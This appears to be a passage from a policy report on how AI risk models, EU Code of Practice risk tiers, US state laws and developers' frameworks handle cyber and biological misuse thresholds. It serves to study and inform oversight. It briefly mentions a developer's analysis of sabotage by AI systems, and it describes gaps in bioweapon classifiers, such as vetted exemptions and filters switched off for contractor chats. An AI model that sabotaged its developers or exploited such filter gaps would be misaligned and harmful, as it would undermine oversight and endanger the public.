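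Their example network links the quality of AI-written phishing messages and the strength of email filters, among other things, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network is only an illustration, but a study they cite shows why defences matter. People clicked on 54% of AI-written, personalised phishing messages, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. An AI detector in the same study caught 97.25% of phishing messages. If it did as well in practice, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages (2.75% × 54%) would both reach an employee and get a click, compared with 12% of ordinary messages at a firm without the detector.

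A network can also allow for dependence between these numbers, which SaferAI's simulation mostly leaves out. For example, the detector's success rate might fall as messages become more convincing.

Modellers can also reason backwards from an outcome. Suppose half of all firms have the detector and every firm receives the same number of AI-written messages. If an employee clicks on one of these messages, the probability that their firm has the detector falls from 50% to 2.7%. Jackson and colleagues want to use this reasoning to find the conditions most likely to lead to an intolerable outcome. To set a capability threshold, a modeller would instead raise the AI capability in the risk model step by step, keeping defences at a realistic level, until the probability of that outcome reached the limit.

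In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the probability tables this approach requires can grow exponentially. A yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. They also acknowledge that a standard network can't contain loops, such as when better defences change the attacks and the new attacks change the defences again.

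The Berkeley paper on phishing sets no numerical threshold. Jackson and colleagues found no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities that a network needs. They also regard what is intolerable as a question for society that better statistics would not settle.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who identified a problem that affects all these methods. A model that covers only a few of the ways AI could cause harm gives a lower bound on the total harm, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that a release stays within a limit.

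A lower bound on harm can justify holding a model back, because if a few scenarios alone exceed the tolerable harm, the total almost certainly does too. But if they stay below it, the developer learns little. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, late-2025 AI adds $142 million in harm, well below $1 billion, but the scenario covers only about one in 30 of the people SaferAI believes work for ransomware operators. If AI helped the others as much, the total would be more than $4 billion. The top of SaferAI's simulated range isn't an upper bound either, because the simulation leaves out the same people.

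A regulator could give each scenario a share of the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US regulator of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. That worked because the regulator knew the main dangers, but nobody has a complete list of ways to misuse a general-purpose AI system. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of key scenarios, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats the advice because complete models are difficult to build.

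Anterola and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from a worldwide total, but their result isn't an upper bound either. Leaving out what existing attackers gain from AI makes it too low, although ignoring AI's benefits for defenders has the opposite effect. They also assume that attempts rise by at most 20%, although they accept that autonomous AI could increase them far more.

The workshop participants favoured several models with different assumptions. If the models rank safeguards in the same order, a developer can choose between safeguards with more confidence, even when the damage estimates differ widely. Jackson and colleagues suggest lower bounds may be good enough for choosing between safeguards. Agreement among the models that a release is safe would be weaker evidence, because the same kind of attack could be missing from all of them.

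## What the law requires developers to decide in advance

To work back from harm to a capability threshold, someone must decide how much harm is tolerable. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced AI models make that decision themselves and justify it to a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice requires them to write down their criteria before release, but it sets no limit on deaths, damage or probability. Laws in California and New York contain figures (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but these only define which events count as catastrophic and don't set an acceptable probability for them.

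### Who has to comply

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The term means roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out one way to meet the requirement in its chapter on safety and security.

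The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft the Code. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, co-wrote the 2024 paper that recommended using risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, and the Code takes a similar approach.

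The duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the duties the chapter covers. Signing doesn't prove compliance. Only an official EU technical standard would create a legal presumption that a company complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

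### From scenarios to an estimate

The chapter contains ten commitments. Under Commitment 2, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

To analyse the risks under Commitment 3, the developer gathers background information, tests the model, builds a risk model from the scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. The Code uses "risk modelling" more broadly than this report does, to mean any structured way of tracing how an AI model could lead to harm.

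Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. A developer that ran a simulation like SaferAI's and one that wrote "moderate" could therefore both meet this part of the text.

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for modelling and estimation, and its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Now that SaferAI and GovAI have published numerical models, the regulator could argue that a one-word estimate of cyber risk no longer meets this standard. A developer could reply that SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

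The developer reports its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. That comparison shows how much the safeguards help, but not how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. The Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber risk refer to uplift, since both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, but the Code doesn't specify a baseline or a threshold for "significantly".

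### What a systemic risk tier must contain

Commitment 4 requires developers to set risk acceptance criteria and apply them. For CBRN and cyber risks, Measure 4.1 requires the criteria to include systemic risk tiers, which must meet three conditions:

- The developer must define each tier by what the model can do. It may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures.
- Each tier must be measurable.
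- The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.

A developer therefore can't define a cyber tier by harm alone, for example as $1 billion of added damage a year, but it can attach that figure to a capability. The glossary explicitly connects the two by defining a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk". Developers may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside the four compulsory ones, and only if tiers would be unsuitable.

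The glossary does not define "measurable", but at a minimum a tester should be able to tell whether a model has reached the tier. The Code elsewhere requires tests to be reproducible, so a developer would struggle to defend a tier that only its own staff could check.

This condition is harder to meet for biology than for cyber. Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a biological floor because no existing test was good enough, but a signatory must still define a tier. The signatory will probably have to measure one stage of an attack, such as laboratory troubleshooting, or rely on slow and expensive trials with people.

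Developers must include a tier that their model has not reached, which makes them plan for the next level of capability. They must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. They may base these dates on surveys and other joint forecasts. Such forecasts can predict a capability years later than it arrives, as those in the 2025 biology survey did.

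A developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall systemic risk, and why that keeps both acceptable. The Code gives no method for combining risks, so developers are left with the problem identified at Jackson and colleagues' workshop. An estimate based on a few scenarios can't show that the total risk is small enough.

The developer must approve the document containing its criteria, called a Safety and Security Framework, no later than two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and can change it afterward. The text doesn't forbid raising a tier that a new model is about to reach, but the developer would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

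### The safety margin

When a developer compares its model with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or attackers get around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model that fails ten times in a row appears to be below the tier, but its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To allow for this, a developer could count the tier as reached once a model averages 20 steps. Under that rule, Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, would have reached the tier, but Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and never finished, would not.

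### When the risk is not acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

Reaching a risk tier doesn't automatically stop a release. The developer can restrict access to vetted users or strengthen its filters, then judge the risk again. The decision therefore includes how to release the model, and the Code's examples of safeguards include staged access and delaying the release of downloadable weights. The rule also covers models that a company is developing for the market but uses only internally.

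The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. In its report to the AI Office, it must justify that decision in detail, describe the safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

### Criteria that would and would not fit

The table applies the three conditions to four invented cyber criteria.

| Criterion | Fits the text? | Reason |
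|---|---|---|
| The model gives criminals "meaningful uplift" | No | No agreed way to measure it |
| The model adds more than $1 billion of damage a year | Not alone | Describes harm, not a capability |
| The model completes The Last Ones at least once in 120 runs | Yes, if it has not yet done so | Names a capability and a test |
| The same, for a model that has already done so | Not alone | Needs a higher tier that the model has not reached |

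To satisfy the rest of Measure 4.1, the developer in the third row would have to state what happens at the tier (for example, that only vetted users get access), add a margin and justify the level. It could justify the level with Anterola and colleagues' calculation, in which advanced attacks add $1 billion a year in harm at a completion rate of 2.5%, about the lowest rate that 120 runs would reliably reveal. The AI Office could object that this justification leaves out the much larger harm from common attacks.

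A developer can set a lax criterion that still fits the Code's wording. One developer could set its biological tier at a 10-point gain in science graduates' success at making influenza virus, as Righetti proposed, and another could set it at a 50-point gain. Both tiers would describe a capability that a trial could measure. In the hand calculation for Righetti's model, with nothing else changed, the yearly probability of an epidemic would be about 0.6% at the lower tier and 2% at the higher one. At his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 14,000 and 54,000 expected deaths a year. The AI Office could reject the higher tier as not "appropriate", but the Code contains no figure that would settle whether it is.

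### How the drafts changed

Before the Code was final, its drafters removed one possible source of such figures, the key performance indicators that would have helped the regulator judge whether a company was keeping its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) no longer contained them and had stronger reporting commitments instead. The drafters then cut the commitments on systemic risk from 16 in that draft to ten in the final text, one of which is still devoted to risk acceptance.

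Without the indicators, compliance depends heavily on words such as "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This wording allows the AI Office to expect more as methods improve, but makes it harder for developers to know beforehand whether their criteria will pass.

### Who should choose the limit

In July 2025, there was little to base a fixed limit on. SaferAI did not publish its nine cyber models until that December, and their ranges are very wide. A limit based on a particular test would also have quickly become outdated, as Anterola and colleagues' cyber floor did. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, wants closer scrutiny of developers but considers it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards.

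One argument against letting developers set their own criteria is that they profit from a release, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A company with strict tiers may also lose customers to one with lenient tiers. Aircraft makers have the same incentives, but the US aviation regulator does not let them decide what rate of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

The Code's main protection against lenient criteria is that developers must justify them. Martino Lena objects that developers still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Choices that look purely technical can also affect how a model is classified. When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have completed the task. This makes a test more likely to overstate an ability than to miss it. Another developer could count refusals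 as failures and conclude that an equally capable model had not reached its tier.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements. Each developer would state what it had chosen and why, so outsiders could compare companies and spot outliers. This would work less well if every developer chose a lenient level, because none would stand out.

A public authority and developers could also split the decision. The authority would decide how much harm is tolerable, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society, and developers would propose the capabilities and tests that correspond to that level. The authority would then need a risk model it trusted enough to check their proposals.

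### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

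The law doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to count as "material". Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so the harm is clearly large enough, but the law leaves open whether a yearly probability of 0.15%, or even 1%, is material.

The definition also fits the biological risk models better than the cyber ones. For biology, it covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a weapon, with a rough baseline that excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. For cyber, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The criminals in SaferAI's scenarios use AI as a tool, so their attacks may not count, and most would cost far less than $1 billion. A destructive worm could cost more, but a hacker who used AI to write it and then released it would arguably be providing the human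 oversight.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, drops the ban and uses California's definition.

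| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Acceptable probability | None set | None set | None set |
| Who chooses the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Condition for release | Developer judges the risk acceptable | Developer follows its own framework | Developer follows its own framework |
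| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The ban would have come closest in either state to a rule on acceptable risk, although judges or regulators would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The EU's Code comes closer to such a rule than either state's final law, because a signatory may not proceed until it has judged the risk acceptable.

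### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

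The European Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office used those powers within weeks, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their duties under Article 55.

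The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers could prompt a review of the acceptance criteria, because the Code requires a developer to reassess its framework if an incident suggests that its risks are not acceptable.

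Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, or between two and seven people for each of the 5 to 15 companies the Code's drafters had in mind. The drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

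An amendment to the AI Act, adopted in May 2026, postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendment was under negotiation, concluded that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

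Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to relax its criteria if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This guidance limits the problem of developers using one another as a baseline, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable.

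The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company should own, monitor and oversee risks, and who should provide assurance that the process works. How a company assigns these roles can affect how honestly it applies its criteria, but not how strict the criteria are.

### Risk models paid for by the Commission

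The Commission is also paying for its own risk models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead a three-year project with SaferAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, with GovAI as a subcontractor for threat modelling. The consortium will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, develop tests from them, and use those tests to assess leading AI models.

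The thresholds are meant to guide further testing and will not bind developers. They could still give the AI Office something to compare a developer's tiers with, such as the 10-point and 50-point gains in the biological example.

The budget is small for this much work. The contract is part of a €9 million tender, announced in May 2025, that also covers cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for CBRN risks and €2 million for cyber offence. The CBRN money would pay for roughly one laboratory trial like Active Site's, with little left over, so the consortium will probably have to rely on expert judgement for many of its inputs, as the published models do.

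SaferAI and GovAI produced most of those published models, so the Commission has hired some of the most experienced groups in a small field. Their new models may share assumptions with the old ones, in which case agreement between the old and new models would be only weak evidence that either is right.

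## How developers responded

Most large Western AI developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, but their published thresholds for biological and cyber misuse do not quantify acceptable harm. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, in phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm without giving a figure. The risk models have had some influence. Anthropic cited Righetti's epidemic model in a February 2026 report, but rated the risk from its own models only in words.

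### Who signed the Code

According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Code's safety chapter applies to only a few of them, because it covers only the most advanced models.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as supporting AI safety but finding other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It also called the copyright provisions an overreach.

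Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet (2025) reports. Google signed, but was concerned that slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets and departures from copyright norms could hold back AI in Europe, according to CADE's *Google to sign EU's AI Code of Practice*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release downloadable models, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

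Under the Code, the public sees at most a summary of a developer's risk tiers, so outsiders depend on the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, which may differ from what the AI Office receives. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic says it deals with additional legal requirements in separate documents.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table summarizes them and adds a later change by Anthropic and a rule from xAI's August 2025 risk management framework.

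| Company | Type of criterion | What would meet the cyber criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Capability | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Capability | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
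| Google DeepMind | Expected harm | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Meta | Outcome | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network, rapid exploitation of unknown flaws, or widespread damage through fraud |
| Microsoft, "High" | Capability | "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| xAI | Test score | Answering at least one in 20 restricted requests |
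| Anthropic | None since February 2026 | – |

xAI's rule covers biological as well as cyber requests. It measures how well the safeguards work, so a very capable model could pass as easily as a weak one. The Code requires tiers based on capability, which means that this rule alone would not be enough for the AI Office.

The companies' criteria for biology are more alike. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta consider how much a model would help people with limited skills to make a weapon, and OpenAI compares this help with that of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind also uses its expected-harm wording for biology. Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. These people are similar to the science graduates in Righetti's model, but Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase in their success rate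 would be significant.

Google DeepMind's cyber criterion is the closest to the published risk models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that this criterion compares harm with a world without generative AI, whereas OpenAI's cyber criteria specify no baseline. But Google DeepMind's criterion gives no figure for "severe". If "severe" meant $1 billion a year, SaferAI's estimate of $142 million for late-2025 AI in the ransomware scenario would be far below the threshold, while Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion for unfiltered public access to Claude Mythos Preview would far exceed it.

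A model could meet OpenAI's "High" criterion without meeting Google DeepMind's if it can attack hardened targets but defenders prevent most of the damage. The reverse is also possible, if a model that can't break into hardened systems helps millions of criminals write better phishing messages.

Meta is the only company in the Forum's table to list large-scale fraud as a severe outcome. Microsoft places some help with phishing at "Medium", its second-lowest level. Anterola and colleagues estimate that phishing and business email fraud account for $34.2 billion, or half, of the added harm. If their rough figures are about right, most companies' cyber thresholds don't cover a large part of the expected damage.

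### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, is meant to prevent "severe harm". The April 2025 version defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI does not attach a probability to either figure. The cyber thresholds in the Forum's table also don't include probabilities or sums of money.

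OpenAI's definition doesn't include a probability, so it can't be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. California's law has the same gap. Righetti's view that an added $100 billion a year meets the definition also rests on a mismatched comparison, because his figure is an average over many years, most of them without an epidemic, while OpenAI's figures describe the size of the harm if it happens.

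The definition is harder to apply to cybercrime, where the total comes from many small losses. Even Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67.9 billion a year is below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions, and no single ransomware attack on a small firm comes near that level. A destructive worm might, since Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for one attack is $150 billion, at the lower edge of OpenAI's range.

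### Ratings based on what tests could not rule out

Developers have often applied stronger safeguards before they had clear evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" biological rating in July 2025 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cyber in February 2026 on similar grounds.

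In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company later rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest rating.

Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Frontier Red Team wrote in a post that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training make a weapon.

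The main trial in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, was inconclusive. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, while people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, with a margin of error of 13 points. Anthropic had set the threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70%. The model's result was below that threshold, but the margin of error extended to 76%, so the trial couldn't rule out that the model exceeded it. Every plan also contained a critical failure.

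Treating doubtful cases as if they had crossed the threshold is sensible when a mistake could kill many people, but it makes the ratings harder to use in a risk model. A "High" rating can mean either that an AI model has the capability or that the tests were too weak to rule it out. A modeller who assumes that every model rated "High" has the capability will tend to overestimate the risk.

Anthropic no longer runs this trial on its most capable models. It gives ASL-3 protections to any model that automated tests suggest is at least as capable as Opus 4, and runs the trial only on weaker models that might not need those protections. This saves money where the decision is already clear, but the models of most interest to risk modellers may have no trial results.

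### Anthropic's changes

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests in its policy with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because tests set in advance could miss new risks or be too strict. It also dropped a numerical safety margin on the grounds that the science was not yet good enough to set a precise one.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy also described cyber capabilities that could pose serious risks, such as automating sophisticated destructive attacks. As Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic had written that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The Forum's report of 13 February nevertheless listed the description as Anthropic's cyber threshold. Eleven days later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the cyber category.

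Anthropic still tests cyber abilities. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits. But under the policy, no cyber result would require stronger safeguards. Because Anthropic signed the Code, the document it gives the AI Office should still include a cyber tier.

Anthropic's policy focuses on harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", a much higher bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An AI model could therefore get OpenAI's highest cyber rating without meeting any cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy. None of the published cyber risk models predicts damage on the scale Anthropic's policy describes. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic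 needs to deal with them in practice.

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic promises. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

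For known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This limits added risk but sets no numerical threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

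In May 2026, Anthropic revised its separate threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, explaining on its policy page that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The February risk report had described weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, in force since July, the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

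The new wording lowers the level of harm required but narrows the ways AI could contribute to it. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. It compares the model's help with that of the best AI of 2023. These details make the threshold clearer, but it would still be difficult to design a test of whether AI can replace a leading specialist.

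The narrower wording appears to affect whether newer models cross the threshold. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not uplift well-resourced groups making new weapons. It later concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below the threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Under the reasoning it had used for Opus 4.6, Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold. thezvi criticises the narrower wording for ignoring ways a model can help other than by replacing experts.

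MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the next version, Mythos 5.1, and noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The most recent automated test that MCNAIR knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026.

### Numbers in the risk reports

In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic cited one of the published risk models, Righetti's paper, as preliminary evidence that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks. Anthropic added that the methods are still very uncertain, and the passage doesn't repeat his estimates. The company had announced that its risk reports would "quantify risk", but it rated its models' contribution to the risk from known weapons in words, as "very low but not negligible".

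Other parts of the report use similar reasoning without citing the published models. Anthropic writes that the expected harm from biological attacks is substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small", which follows from multiplying frequency by severity. In its analysis of sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic reasons that if AI raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. This example doesn't include a starting probability, so it gives no absolute estimate.

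To show how severe biological harm could be, the report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States, including the value of lives lost. If an attack that severe had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be $16 billion a year. Anthropic would need to give a probability to turn its rating into an estimate comparable with Righetti's.

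The report also contains information on release conditions that Righetti's model lacks. Anthropic runs classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, but exempts some vetted users. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users are also exempt. The filters also don't apply to a separate product for people with US security clearances.

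Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from the 10,000 exemptions. If all 10,000 went to people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and vetting screened out no attackers, they would make 0.003 serious attempts a year at his rates. If AI doubled their laboratory success rate from 20% to 40%, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise by about 0.008 percentage points, less than 1% of the 1.2-point rise in the hand calculation for unrestricted access. This estimate covers only the exempted users, not people who get past the filters or steal someone else's access.

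Anthropic later found a larger gap in its classifiers. They did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second risk report, in August 2026. It raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), although no rating in the report was above "low".

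A rating in words shows the direction of such a change but not its size. Readers could estimate the size only if Anthropic disclosed how many contractors had access, how carefully it had vetted them and whether anyone had asked for dangerous help. The number of conversations alone is of little use, since one determined attacker might need only a few dozen over several months.

Anthropic reports two levels of risk, neither quite the same as the uplift that modellers calculate. "Marginal" risk is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would cause if every developer had similar models and safeguards. In February, Anthropic thought its rating for known weapons applied to both. If the absolute risk becomes high and Anthropic wants to continue because its marginal risk is low, its policy requires it to compare itself with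 competitors, explain the benefits, and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Forum's report of February 2026 finds that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and its ability to carry out entire attacks without human help. It advises developers to judge these abilities from several kinds of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. Useful signs include finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware and attacking well-protected targets significantly better than existing tools do.

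The Forum recommends that, before testing, developers write scenarios that name the attacker, the steps of the attack and the estimated impact. It also recommends that they state their assumptions, look for the steps where AI would help most, and consider linking each scenario to test results. This resembles the early stages of SaferAI's method, including the use of benchmarks as indicators. But the Forum doesn't tell developers to assign a probability to each step or multiply the results into an annual estimate.

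The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave room for judgement and make companies hard to compare. Several thresholds depend on how well protected the target is, but there is no agreed definition of "state of the art" security. The Forum also considers it an open question how test results translate into risk.

Most of the thresholds concern low-skilled attackers, and the Forum warns that highly skilled groups may be able to do more harm. SaferAI's nine scenarios and the experts' answers in the worm survey give that warning some support.

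### Capabilities or estimated harm

Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test for capabilities. The Forum argues that thresholds based on the computing power used in training are easier to check but track risk poorly. Thresholds based on risk measure the right thing, but developers can't apply them reliably because estimates of future harm are too complex and uncertain, and the very wide ranges in the published models support this.

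Testing for capabilities has become harder, though. By February 2026, every Anthropic model with a reported result on the Virology Capabilities Test had beaten the human experts' average, so Anthropic used the scores only to track the trend. Developers can measure a score precisely and still not know whether it amounts to "significant" help. Anthropic says its results are hard to translate into real danger because it doesn't know enough about who the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical skill matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

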